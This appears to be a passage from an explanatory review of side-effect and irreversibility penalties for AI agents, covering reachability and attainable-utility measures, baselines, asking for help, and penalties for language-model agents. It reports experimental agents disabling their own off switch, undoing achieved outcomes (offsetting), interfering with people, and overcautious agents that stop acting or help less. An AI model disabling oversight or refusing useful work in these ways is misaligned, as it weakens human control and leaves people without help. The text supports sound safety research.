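Krakovna and colleagues instead subtract a penalty from the task reward at each step:

r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_t+1; s′_t+1)

Here r is the task reward for action a_t, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far the actual state deviates from the baseline, and β is the weight the designer gives to that deviation. There are several ways to define d. For now, suppose that breaking something beyond repair counts as a deviation of 1 and that the robot is penalized for it once.

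Going around the vase costs the robot 2 points, so it takes the detour if β is above 2. The omelette pays 50 points, so the robot makes it if β is below 50. Any β between 2 and 50 therefore protects the vase and produces the omelette. (If the recipe takes three eggs and each one counts separately, the upper limit falls to 50/3, or about 17.)

The penalty works here because the agent gives up little reward by avoiding the harm and gains a lot from the necessary damage. Suppose instead that an office agent can gain 5 points by posting a letter and 20 points by deleting the only copy of some family photos to free disk space. Both acts are irreversible and have a deviation of 1.

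| β | Does it post the letter? | Does it delete the photos? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes (5 − 3 = 2) | Yes (20 − 3 = 17) |
| 10 | No (5 − 10 = −5) | Yes (20 − 10 = 10) |
| 30 | No (5 − 30 = −25) | No (20 − 30 = −10) |

The agent posts the letter only if β is below 5 and spares the photos only if β is above 20, so no value of β gives the right behaviour. More generally, the agent performs an irreversible act when its gain divided by its deviation is greater than β. A single β can separate needed acts from harmful ones only if every needed act has a higher ratio than every harmful one. This isn't guaranteed, because a harmful act can bring a very large gain by the agent's own measure.

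Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe a chemical plant where the penalty favours the more harmful process. The agent is rewarded for production and penalised for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose one process earns 100 points a day and releases a tonne of toxic waste, while another earns the same and releases three tonnes of oxygen. With a penalty of β per tonne, the agent's total is 100 − β with the toxic process and 100 − 3β with the clean one. The agent therefore prefers the toxic process for any β between 0 and 100, and shuts the plant down if β is above 100.

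Even when a suitable weight exists, the designer has to find it. Lindner and colleagues warn that the agent can jump straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour, even if the designer cautiously starts with a β so high that the agent does nothing and lowers it until the agent becomes useful. Suppose posting a letter earns 3 points and the detour around the vase still loses 2, so that β has to lie between 2 and 3. If the designer starts at 100 and goes down in steps of 5, the robot will ignore the letter at 5, then post it and break the vase at 0.

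A designer may also want to allow some irreversible change but cap the total. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove that sometimes no fixed weight produces the best plan within such a cap. For example, suppose an agent clearing land gains 0 points for felling no trees, 4 for felling one and 10 for felling two, and loses β points per tree felled. The owner is willing to lose one tree but not two. The agent prefers felling one tree to felling none only if β is below 4. It prefers felling one to felling two only if 4 − β > 10 − 2β, which requires β to be above 6. No value of β meets both conditions, so no weight makes the agent choose to fell just one tree, which is the best plan within the owner's cap.

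Ramirez and colleagues recommend stating the cap directly and letting the training program adjust the penalty weight, raising it while the agent exceeds the cap and lowering it while the agent is below the cap. A cap is also easier to check, whereas a lower penalty weight can look like routine tuning. But a cap on the number of irreversible acts doesn't distinguish between them, so a cook allowed to break three things could break three vases instead of three eggs.

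### Boxes against the wall

*There Is No Turning Back* (2021) compared a penalty on irreversible steps with an outright ban. Both relied on a program's estimates of which steps are irreversible. The penalty subtracted reward for a step that looked hard to reverse. The ban rejected any action that looked irreversible and had the agent draw again until one passed.

*Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested the penalty for irreversible actions on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Ferret, one of the researchers, estimated in the paper that about half of all levels require at least one irreversible push, for instance when a target lies next to a wall. The agent with the penalty still solved virtually all of the 1,000 levels, so it evidently made such pushes when it had to. Learning to estimate reversibility was hard because only about 1% of actions are irreversible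 and some reversible ones take 17 moves to undo.

In this experiment, the task reward gave the agent much of its incentive to avoid harmful pushes. A box in the wrong corner makes a level unsolvable, so the agent loses its reward if it makes a harmful push, while a needed push brings it closer to the reward. The penalty mainly kept the agent from getting stuck while it explored. In the photo example, the task reward doesn't discourage the harm, because the agent gets its 20 points even if it deletes the photos.

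The researchers tested the filter on tasks that needed no irreversible act. In Cartpole, an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The researchers raised the time limit from 200 steps to 50,000 and trained the estimator only on random runs, which lasted 20 steps on average. With the filter at a suitable threshold, an agent that chose actions at random kept the pole up for all 50,000 steps. Two standard learning algorithms without the filter reached at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps.

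In another test, an agent had to reach a goal across a lawn, and the grass turned brown wherever it stepped. With the filter, it learned to take a stone path and spoiled no grass during training, though it learned more slowly. If every route had crossed the grass, a perfect filter would have kept the agent from ever reaching the goal. None of these tests included both an irreversible step that the task needed and a harmful one that the task rewarded. The penalty failed in the case of the letter and the photos because that case had both.

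Sorstkins and colleagues later objected that a single threshold for a whole environment is imprecise and needs retuning for each new environment. They estimated reversibility separately for each action in each state. These estimates could make a penalty more precise, but they wouldn't measure whether an irreversible act is harmful.

### Asking first

A person can easily see that the letter is acceptable and deleting the photos is not. Lindner and colleagues suggest that, instead of deducting a high penalty from the agent's reward, the designer could have the agent treat it as a signal to ask for feedback. The office agent would then ask about both acts, and its user could approve the letter and refuse the deletion. No value of β could allow the first and prevent the second.

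In the experiments in *When to Ask for Help*, the robot called a person to rescue it from irreversible states, rather than to ask permission before entering them. A classifier estimated whether the robot was still in a reversible state, and when the estimate fell below 0.5, the robot asked the person to reset the environment. To train the classifier, the person labeled past states. Every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so the program could find the first irreversible state by asking about the middle of a run, then about the middle of the half that contained the change, and so on. A run of 100,000 steps needs only about 17 labels this way.

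In a simulated maze, the person labelled about 3,260 states instead of 200,000. Over roughly 3 million steps of training, a simulated robot arm needed 80 resets to learn to put a mug in its place and 124 to insert a peg, up to 15 times fewer than with earlier methods. A running robot that could flip onto its back needed about 750 resets. But a person can put a fallen mug back on the table only if it is still whole. When a task involves breaking eggs or deleting photos, the agent has to ask before it acts, because a reset can't undo the damage.

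A later theoretical paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), covers that case. It explains the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which an agent has two unfamiliar actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can find out which is which only by trying one. Without further information, no algorithm can guarantee a good result.

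An agent can take the irreversible steps a task needs if a mentor shows it the right action, but it would be of little use if it always needed the mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, an algorithm either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But they also found that if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn when mistakes are harmless, an agent that can ask for help can also learn it when mistakes are catastrophic, and it asks less and less often.

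In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended this result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. Their agent asks when its situation is unlike any it has met before. Over time, its average shortfall against the mentor and its rate of asking both approach zero, without any resets. The approach may be very slow, however. Their bound on the total shortfall after T steps grows as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of dimensions that describe a state. The bound on the average shortfall per step therefore shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)). Halving it takes 2^4, or 16, times as many steps with one dimension, and 2^22, or about 4 million, times as many with ten.

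This approach lets the agent make the omelette without any measure of reversibility. The mentor breaks eggs and walks around vases, and the agent learns to do the same. But the theorem compares the agent with its mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor would learn to be careless.

Asking also takes time and attention. Suppose a question loses q points, an act has probability p of being harmful, and the harm would lose H points. If the person always answers correctly, asking is worthwhile when pH is greater than q. With q = 1 and a one-in-500 chance of harm, the agent should ask if the harm would lose 1,000 points but not if it would lose 10. Irreversibility is a reason to ask only when it makes H large, so an agent that asks about every letter asks too often.

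Asking users too many questions can also make their answers worse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and a survey, found that how closely software practitioners watched an agent depended partly on time and fatigue. According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a study of five commercial agents, the only alternative these agents offer to constant permission requests is AI guardrails, which users can't always control.

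Language models take reversibility into account when they judge a proposed act. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, gave ten models pairs of scenarios that differed in one feature. In one pair, the agent either moved a file to the trash, where the user could restore it for 30 days, or deleted it permanently. The models went ahead less often when the act was irreversible, by 16.7 to 63.3 percentage points, although some pairs also differed in other ways.

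When the models carried out the tasks with software tools, all ten asked less often than they had when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of its judgments but in only 4.2% of the tasks it carried out. The two settings differed in several ways, including whether the model saw a proposed action, so the cause isn't clear. Still, a model's stated caution is poor evidence that it will stop and ask while carrying out a task.

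### Saving the irreversible step for last

An agent can make an irreversible step safer by taking it after everything else has succeeded. Database designers group operations into transactions, each of which either takes full effect or has no effect. The lecture slides *The Transaction Concept* describe a system that keeps a log so that it can undo actions where possible. "Real" actions, which it can't undo, have to wait for the commit, when the whole transaction becomes permanent.

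Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) apply this to language-model agents in *Atomix*. In their example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car and then sends a confirmation email. It makes the reservations immediately because it can cancel them, though the hotel charges a cancellation fee. Atomix holds the email until all the reservations have succeeded. If the flight reservation fails, Atomix cancels the others and discards the email. If each reservation succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, an agent that sent the email first would send a false confirmation about 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³).

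In a test with 500 valid and 500 invalid messages, Atomix sent all the valid ones and none of the invalid ones. This result depends on someone having correctly marked the messages as irreversible. If a transaction contains two irreversible acts, the first may succeed and the second fail, and no software at this level can prevent that.

Atomix doesn't check by itself whether the user would want the result. It would wait until the rest of the clean-up had succeeded and then delete the photos. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that checks a whole task against a set of constraints before it releases any outside effect, but somebody still has to write the constraint that protects the photos.

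Some irreversible steps can't wait until the end of a task. A cook has to break eggs before frying them, and a surgeon has to cut before removing anything. They can still do the reversible work first, such as checking that the stove works or that the hospital has the right blood, so that less can go wrong afterward.

An agent can also rehearse on a copy. *TomasuLLM* (2026) describes a system in which a software agent works ahead in overlays, which are copies that store only the agent's changes. The system accepts a result only after validating it. It is designed for speed, and agents finished their tasks 1.27 to 1.35 times as fast. An audit of 4,010 records found no wrongly accepted results.

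Rehearsing a step on a copy can reveal mistakes before they matter, but only mistakes that affect something in the copy. A copy of a mail server doesn't include the people who read the mail, so the rehearsal won't show how the step affects them. A rehearsed deletion of the photos would appear to succeed unless a person looked at the result and objected.

### When waiting does the damage

Constraints, questions and commit points all make the agent hold back, which helps only if holding back is safe. It usually is for a cleaning robot, but Lindner and colleagues point out that a car on a highway will probably crash if the agent driving it does nothing. If the penalty applies to any difference from what would have happened had the agent done nothing, the baseline is a crash, and the agent would be penalized for staying on the road.

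Suppose a delivery robot could break down the door of a burning house and let the occupants out. Breaking the door has a deviation of 1, so the robot would lose β points. The delivery task doesn't reward a rescue, and an inaction baseline doesn't penalize the robot for the fire's damage, because the fire would have happened without it. The robot would therefore gain no points by breaking the door, so it leaves the door shut.

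Penalizing the robot for any difference from the house's starting state would count the fire damage against it, but would also count changes that people want. Krakovna and colleagues show that such a penalty can lead a robot in a sushi restaurant to take a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it.

Waiting for permission can also do permanent damage when minutes matter. Suppose a medical agent recommends emergency surgery for bleeding patients and is right 95% of the time. Waiting for a doctor to confirm lowers the survival chance of patients who need surgery by 10 percentage points, and unnecessary surgery kills 2% of the patients who have it. Among 1,000 patients, waiting causes 950 × 0.10 = 95 deaths and prevents 50 × 0.02 = 1. Both the operation and a death during the wait are irreversible, so irreversibility alone gives no reason to prefer waiting. For a slow-growing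 tumour, waiting for the same check would add almost no risk, and the check would be well worth making.

People can settle some of these questions before the emergency. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a safe default action to use instead of doing nothing, though they warn that this takes time and isn't always feasible. For the car, that action might be slowing down and pulling over. A homeowner could also give the robot permission in advance to break doors in a fire. When Pochampally gave three language models written rules about when to act and when to ask, they scored between 97.3% and 100%. Their few errors were all unnecessary questions, which would be dangerous in a fire.

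## Can a penalty measure how much has been lost?

A useful penalty would grow with the damage. The simplest penalty based on the return probability doesn't. Krakovna and colleagues call it unreachability:

d_UR(s_t; s′_t) = 1 − R(s_t; s′_t)

Here s_t is the present state, s′_t is the baseline (for now, the starting state), and R is the return probability. If the robot can certainly get back, unreachability is 0. If the robot breaks a vase, R falls to 0 and unreachability rises to its maximum of 1, where it stays even if the robot breaks ninety-nine more.

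The agent loses β times this deviation at every step, so the penalty can even encourage further damage. Suppose a robot cook has broken its first egg and now loses 1 + β points per step until the meal is ready. Going around a vase takes two more steps than going through it, so the detour reduces its score by 2 + 2β points. A higher β gives the robot a stronger incentive to break the vase, just as it did when the state included a clock.

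### Counting lost states and lost goals

Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability to fix this. It covers every state the agent might want to get to, rather than only the starting one:

d_RR(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) Σ_s max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

S is the set of all states, |S| is their number, and the sum runs over each state s. Each term is how much harder s is to reach now than from the baseline. Taking the maximum with 0 prevents states that have become easier to reach from reducing the penalty. In the nine-square room, the robot can reach all seventeen states at the start, but once it breaks the vase, it can reach only the nine in which the vase is broken. It has lost eight of seventeen states, so the deviation is 8/17, or about 0.47.

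Either measure can also take account of delay, by replacing the return probability with

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γ_r^N]

where N is again the number of steps from x to y, and γ_r is a discount factor slightly below 1. With γ_r = 0.99, a state ten steps away scores 0.90 and an unreachable one scores 0. The measure has to treat going and returning separately. As *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* proves, if a planner assumes the same travel time in both directions, an irreversible outcome adds only a limited amount to a plan's cost, however long the episode.

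Attainable utility replaces states with goals:

d_AU(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|G|) Σ_g |V_g(s′_t) − V_g(s_t)|

G is a set of auxiliary goals, which the agent isn't pursuing, and |G| is the number of goals in it. V_g(s) is the largest total reward the agent could collect from state s if it pursued goal g, with later rewards discounted. Taking the absolute value means that gains count as well as losses. Relative reachability is roughly the special case where each state has one goal, reaching that state, and only losses count. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that both measures concern what the agent itself could do.

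Attainable utility also gives a formal reason to value reversibility. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) proves that being able to go back limits how much an agent can lose. Suppose every goal gives a reward between 0 and 1 per step, with discount factor γ. If the agent can certainly return to its starting state within k steps, its attainable utility for any goal has fallen by at most a fraction 1 − γ^k of the maximum possible total discounted reward. With γ = 0.97, the value used in the paper's experiments, the loss is at most 6% of that maximum if the agent can return within two steps, and at most 46% if it can return within twenty. The converse doesn't hold, because an agent that can't return may have lost almost everything or almost nothing.

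### The choice of baseline

If the baseline is the starting state, the penalty includes changes the agent didn't cause. Once the customer in the sushi restaurant eats the dish, the robot can no longer reach any state where the dish is uneaten, and it is penalized for that loss. The robot therefore takes the dish off the conveyor belt to stop the customer from eating it. Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour interference.

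An inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the robot has no reason to stop the customer. But this baseline gives the agent an incentive to undo what it has achieved, which is called offsetting. For example, suppose a vase on a conveyor belt will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. In the inaction world the vase is broken. With the vase on the floor, the agent would need a few extra steps to reach the broken-vase states. A discounted measure counts states as less reachable when they take longer to reach, so it gives the agent a small penalty at every step. The agent can stop these penalties by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting the 50 points.

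A stepwise inaction baseline instead compares the present state with the one that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its last action. Once the vase is on the floor, it would stay whole without further action, so the agent has nothing to offset. But on its own, this comparison misses delayed damage. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline includes the breakage. To catch such damage, the program has to simulate what would happen next with and without the action, which requires a good model of the world.

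Krakovna at first considered the stepwise baseline the best of the three but had changed her mind by the 2021 AXRP interview. Her example is an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. One step later, the baseline includes the open door, so the penalty discourages the agent from closing it, even though wind or burglars might get in. People want the agent to offset this particular effect. The ordinary inaction baseline would encourage the agent to close the door, but the longer the agent works, the less its surroundings resemble a world where it never acted. Krakovna found every existing proposal unsatisfying.

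Because the driving agent would crash if it did nothing, it also gets no penalty under either inaction baseline for other damage the crash would have caused, such as spilling coffee in the car. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related reference point that Kosoy suggested in 2021, which is how well things would go if the agent always handed its decisions to a human. This would work better for the car, but it requires predicting what the human would do.

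### What the gridworlds showed

Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations in three small grid worlds. Sushi tests for interference and Vase for offsetting. In Box, which Leike and colleagues had designed, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can take the short route and push the box down into a corner, where it stays for good, or take a slightly longer route and push the box to the right, where the agent can still move it.

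Each agent learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 random seeds. A score of 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 the unsafe one. For each penalty, the researchers picked the best of eight values of its weight, β, using a score the agent never saw, so the results show how each penalty performs when its weight is well chosen.

| World and measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
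|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi: unreachability | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Sushi: relative reachability, attainable utility | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Vase: undiscounted measures that count only losses | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Vase: all other versions | Pass | Fail (one mixed) | Pass |
| Box: unreachability | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Box: relative reachability, attainable utility | Pass | Pass | Pass |

In Box, unreachability scored 0 with every baseline, while relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1. An agent that pushes the box to the right can push it back, but then it is on the wrong side of the box and can't restore the exact starting state. Both routes therefore get the maximum penalty, and the agent takes the shorter one. If the state recorded only the box's position, the push to the right would count as reversible, and unreachability would distinguish the two routes. In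 the interview, Krakovna granted that one could call the result an artefact, but thought it showed something real, since a box beside a wall has lost less freedom than one in a corner. Leike and colleagues had built this difference into their hidden score, which deducts 5 points for a box against a wall and 10 for a box in a corner.

Unreachability's pass in Sushi with a starting-state baseline is an artefact. The agent can't restore the starting state whether or not it takes the dish, so the penalty is constant and has no effect. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in Sushi and 0.98 in Vase but 0 in Box, so only Box tested whether a penalty prevents damage, while Sushi and Vase tested whether it causes new problems.

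*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) tested an agent in five similar worlds, where it could wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a person, disable its own off switch, put a rescued vase back on a belt, or block a pallet on its way to somebody. The agent had 30 auxiliary goals, each assigning every state a random reward between 0 and 1. With a stepwise baseline and simulated consequences, it avoided all five mistakes. With a starting-state baseline it disabled the switch and blocked the pallet, and with an inaction baseline it put the vase back. Relative reachability with an inaction baseline failed the switch and vase tests. Turner and colleagues attributed these failures to the baseline and to counting only losses, and expected relative reachability to pass all five tests with their own design choices.

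The attainable utility penalty counts gains as well as losses because of the off switch. An agent that someone switches off can't achieve any goal, so disabling the switch increases what it can attain. A penalty on losses alone is zero for this action, whereas a penalty on any change is large. With an inaction baseline, Krakovna and colleagues found that agents disabled the switch if the penalty covered only losses of reachability or attainable utility, and left it alone if the penalty covered gains too. But they warn that penalizing gains can impede useful changes. An agent that mends a broken vase would be penalized for the improvement, so a penalty that counts gains measures how much has changed rather than how much has been lost.

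Random goals worked surprisingly well, and in one test five of them were enough. Turner and colleagues infer that making one goal harder to achieve tends to make many others harder too. If so, a designer doesn't need to know which goal matters in order to protect it.

### From one crate to many patterns

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. It warned that relative reachability and attainable utility needed more research before they could work in large, changing worlds. In 2020, Turner's group applied attainable utility to SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal. They trained a program on 100,000 steps of the agent acting at random to compress each view of the game into one number. The auxiliary goal was to make that number high, although nobody had assigned it a meaning.

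The game also contained fragile patterns of green cells that did not affect the task reward. The side-effect score measured how much the final green cells differed from what they would have been without the agent, and each disturbed pattern added roughly 4 points. The table compares the penalized agent with one trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalized agent's | Task reward |
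|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

An agent with a cruder penalty, applied to every cell that differed from the start, caused fewer side effects in the second and fourth tasks but earned less reward. It usually earned nothing when new cells appeared at random. The attainable-utility agent could move crates with little penalty because it could put them back, but it stopped moving altogether at high penalty weights. Results with four or eight auxiliary goals were disappointing, which Turner and colleagues hadn't expected and couldn't fully explain.

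The earlier gridworlds had only one side effect per level, so those tests could show whether an agent caused damage but not how much. SafeLife measured the amount of damage, and the penalty reduced it in all four tasks. These results don't establish whether the penalty itself grew in proportion to the damage.

### The price of the tenth vase

Suppose a room contains n vases, each either whole or broken for good, and a state records only which are whole. There are 2^n states. With every vase whole, the robot can reach all of them, because it can break any selection. Once it has broken k vases, it can reach only the 2^(n−k) states in which those k are broken. With equal weights and no discounting, the relative reachability penalty is

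(2^n − 2^(n−k)) / 2^n = 1 − 2^(−k)

Breaking the first vase carries a penalty of 0.5, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125, and the penalties for all the later vases add up to less than the penalty for the first. In Krakovna and colleagues' worked example with two vases, the penalty for breaking the first is also 0.5.

The designer could instead use attainable utility with one goal per vase, "keep this vase whole", where each goal is worth 1 while the robot can still achieve it. Breaking k of the n vases makes k goals unattainable, so the penalty is k/n and each broken vase adds the same amount.

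Random goals give yet another pattern, in which breaking the last vase matters far more than breaking the first. A patient agent with a random goal would go to the best state it could reach and stay there. If it can reach m states, each with a random reward between 0 and 1, the best is worth m/(m + 1) on average. With ten whole vases, that is 1,024/1,025. Breaking one lowers it to 512/513, a drop of about 0.001. Breaking the last one lowers it from 2/3 to 1/2, a drop of about 0.17.

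| Vases broken, of ten | Unreachability | Relative reachability | One goal per vase | Random goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.750 | 0.2 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.969 | 0.5 | 0.029 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.9 | 0.332 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.999 | 1.0 | 0.499 |

The vases and the damage are the same in every column. The relative reachability penalty rises with each broken vase, so it corrects the defect in the unreachability penalty, but it hardly rises after the first few.

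If the robot cook's eggs and vases both count as breakable objects, breaking three eggs for an omelette incurs 7/8 of the maximum penalty, and destroying everything else in the kitchen would add less than 1/8. With β = 10, breaking a fourth object adds a penalty of 10/16, or about 0.6 points, so the robot won't take a detour that loses 2 points to avoid breaking it. To protect the last of ten objects, β would have to be above 2,048. At that weight, the penalty for the first egg alone would be more than 1,000 points, and the robot would never make a 50-point omelette. The stepwise baseline doesn't help, because it penalizes the robot by the same 1/16 of the maximum for a fourth object even if somebody else broke the first three.

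The count also depends on how many states an object can be in. A wheeled bin that can stand in 100 places or lie crushed in a skip has 101 states. Crushing it puts 100 of them out of reach, which gives a penalty of 0.99. A mural that is either intact or ruined has two states, so ruining it gives a penalty of 0.5. Relative reachability with equal weights therefore penalizes crushing the bin more than ruining the mural, because the number of lost states is a poor measure of lost value.

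### Where the weights come from

The separate weights on states that Krakovna suggested in reply to Armstrong can repair the vase count. With ten vases, the designer could put a weight of 1/10 on each of the ten states in which exactly one vase is whole, and 0 on the other 1,014. Breaking the third vase then rules out only the state in which the third vase is the survivor, so breaking k vases costs k/10. If one vase is an antique, its state can have a larger weight. (For a pair of candlesticks worth more together than apart, the designer would also have to weight a state in which both are intact.)

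A designer can therefore use the formula to set the correct penalty, but only if they already know what each vase is worth. As with Armstrong's bucket, that information has to come from people.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) gives the weights a clearer meaning. Damage matters, on this account, because someone may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. In the simplest version, without a baseline, the agent receives an extra reward at each step that is proportional to

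Σ_i F(i) V_i(s)

as *Be Considerate* (2021) writes it out, where i runs over possible future tasks, F(i) is the weight of task i, and V_i(s) is how well the agent could do it from state s. In deterministic worlds the full method, which adds a baseline, is equivalent to relative reachability. If F(i) is the probability of each task, then a robot that throws out the fire extinguisher loses very little, because it will probably never need one. So the weights have to reflect how much a task matters as well as how likely it is. The paper proposes learning F from human feedback but leaves this to future work.

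Computing the penalty also takes a lot of computation. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, and a room with twenty vases has about a million states and a trillion pairs. A penalty based on one goal per vase would require only twenty value functions, which a neural network can approximate. In SafeLife, which has billions of states, a training run with the attainable utility penalty took 8 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 6 without it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a sample of representative states for relative reachability, but then someone has to choose the states, and the penalty would not protect a mural they left out.

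### Penalties for language-model agents

These experiments date from 2018 to 2020 and used small simulated worlds. Recent work applies penalties to language-model agents, and most of it no longer counts reachable states. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the attainable utility penalty but replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from other models. In one test, a language model played text adventure games, and five smaller models rated each possible action for qualities such as harm, honesty and fairness. The penalty added up how far each rating differed from the rating of a cautious default action.

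Their program adjusts the weight as it goes:

β_{t+1} = β_t + η(ℓ_t − α)

where ℓ_t is the harm observed after action t, α is the average rate of harm the user will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. In the game *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the model committed ethical violations at a rate of 21.5% without a penalty and 10.9% with a target of 10%, while its average reward fell from 54 to 49. In a grid world where the number of vulnerable animals changed with the seasons, the adjustable weight led to less harm than a fixed one in summer (61 against 88). In winter it led to more (55 against 19), because the agent moved about more freely.

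The guarantee covers only the average, so a target of 10% still allows some irreversible violations. The weight also rises only after harm has happened, which is too late to prevent it. Overman and Bayati say that the method is less suited to very rare catastrophes.

Other work penalizes harm more directly. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the comparison with a reference action but subtracts a harm rate instead of a count of lost states. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents received requests for favours, some of them traps that could damage the work of an absent team. A penalty on harmful favours cut the share of trap favours that did damage from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also became less helpful, granting 70.5% of requests instead of 77.5%. *RLVP* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which agents trained on a penalty with no task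 reward had a success rate of zero in every run, much like the SafeLife agent that stopped moving.

Some tools that check an agent's actions before it takes them still use graded reversibility scores. In *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a person records how to undo each action and how much would be lost in doing so, such as a cancellation fee. An action with an exact inverse can score up to 1, one that the agent can only partly compensate for scores less, and an irreversible one scores 0. The program blocks any action that scores below 0.8. In simulated customer-service work, this raised average task reward in eight of eighteen combinations of model and domain, with the largest gains for weaker models handling airline bookings. Kang and colleagues caution that task reward doesn't directly measure prevented harm.

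A sequence of actions gets the score of its worst step, so a plan with one irreversible step and a plan with ten both score 0. Unreachability has the same defect, though it matters less in a program that only blocks or allows actions than in one that has to choose between two damaging plans. *Revisable by Design* (2026) instead measures an agent's actions by the cost of reversing or compensating for them, which allows finer comparisons, such as between a cancelled flight and a cancelled hotel room. But it gives no figure for an act that nothing can compensate for, so an agent can't use it to determine that deleting the family photos is worse than posting the letter.

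## Which severe harms pass the test because they can be undone?

All the penalties described so far depend on what an agent can no longer reach or attain. But a person can suffer badly and then recover fully, and in that case a reversibility rule gives the agent little or no reason to avoid causing the suffering.

### Harms with a way back

Pain can end without leaving a trace. To find out whether a patient is aware during surgery, anaesthetists can inflate a tourniquet around one upper arm before giving the drug that paralyses the muscles. This keeps the drug out of the forearm, so the patient can still squeeze that hand when asked. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* cites a pooled analysis of 22 studies in which 393 of 1,131 apparently anaesthetized patients responded at some point. According to *General Anesthesia*, patients rarely remember such episodes, so asking them afterwards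 misses many. A squeeze shows that the patient heard the request, but not that they felt pain. If one of these patients did feel the incision, but woke with no memory of it and healed normally, their condition afterwards would be the same as if they had felt nothing. Comparing their condition before and after the operation would not reveal the pain.

Confinement can pass the test because it ends when somebody opens the door. Gioino (2026) reports that on 31 March 2026 more than a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis froze at the same time in Wuhan, some on overpasses, and trapped passengers for up to two hours. GDN Online quotes a traffic officer who said the doors could be opened but heavy traffic made some passengers reluctant to get out. Police reported no injuries, according to Insurance Journal's *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* (2026). If a state includes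 only where the passengers are and whether they are hurt, the whole episode was reversible, and a month in a locked cell would be too if the prisoner came out in good health.

Power can be restored after a severe blackout. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power for about ten hours. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, by the European grid operators' association ENTSO-E, calls it Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years. Emergency workers in Spain rescued some 35,000 train and underground passengers, according to Euronews' *Thousands stranded as power outage hits Iberian Peninsula* (2025). Spain had all its power back by 11:00 the next morning.

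Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, estimate that 167 more people than expected died in Spain on the day of the blackout and the two days after it, though the 95% interval is wide, from 28 to 300. They found no clear excess in Portugal. Nor did they find one in Spain over the full week, perhaps because some very frail people died only a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. In a model that records only which power lines are working, the blackout would count as fully reversible. Recording who is alive as well would capture the deaths, but not the hours that passengers spent stranded.

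Lost income can be repaid too. A worker whose pay arrives a month late ends up with the right bank balance, but may have skipped meals in the meantime. People who have to pay debts they don't owe and later get a refund are in a similar position.

Small harms can also add up. Suppose a cleaning robot wakes its owner at three every morning, and the owner always falls back asleep within half an hour. Each disturbance is minor and passes completely, so a rule that evaluates one act at a time will allow all 365 in a year, even though together they make the owner miserable.

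### Ten steps of agony and a cheap cup

A small model shows how far the measure can go wrong. A care robot has to fetch some medicine and can clear its path in two ways, which take equally long. It can swing aside a hoist with a patient in it, which causes the patient severe pain until the robot has put the hoist back. Putting it back takes ten steps and always works. Or the robot can crush a cheap cup that nobody can replace because the maker has stopped producing it.

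With the starting state as the baseline, the unreachability of that state after each act is

Hoist, no discounting: 1 − 1 = 0

Hoist, γ_r = 0.99: 1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 0.10

Cup, with or without discounting: 1 − 0 = 1

Under either version, the robot hurts the patient to save the cup. Undiscounted relative reachability ranks the two actions the same way. Moving the hoist has a penalty of 0 because the robot can still reach every state afterward, while crushing the cup has a penalty of 0.5 because it puts half the states out of reach.

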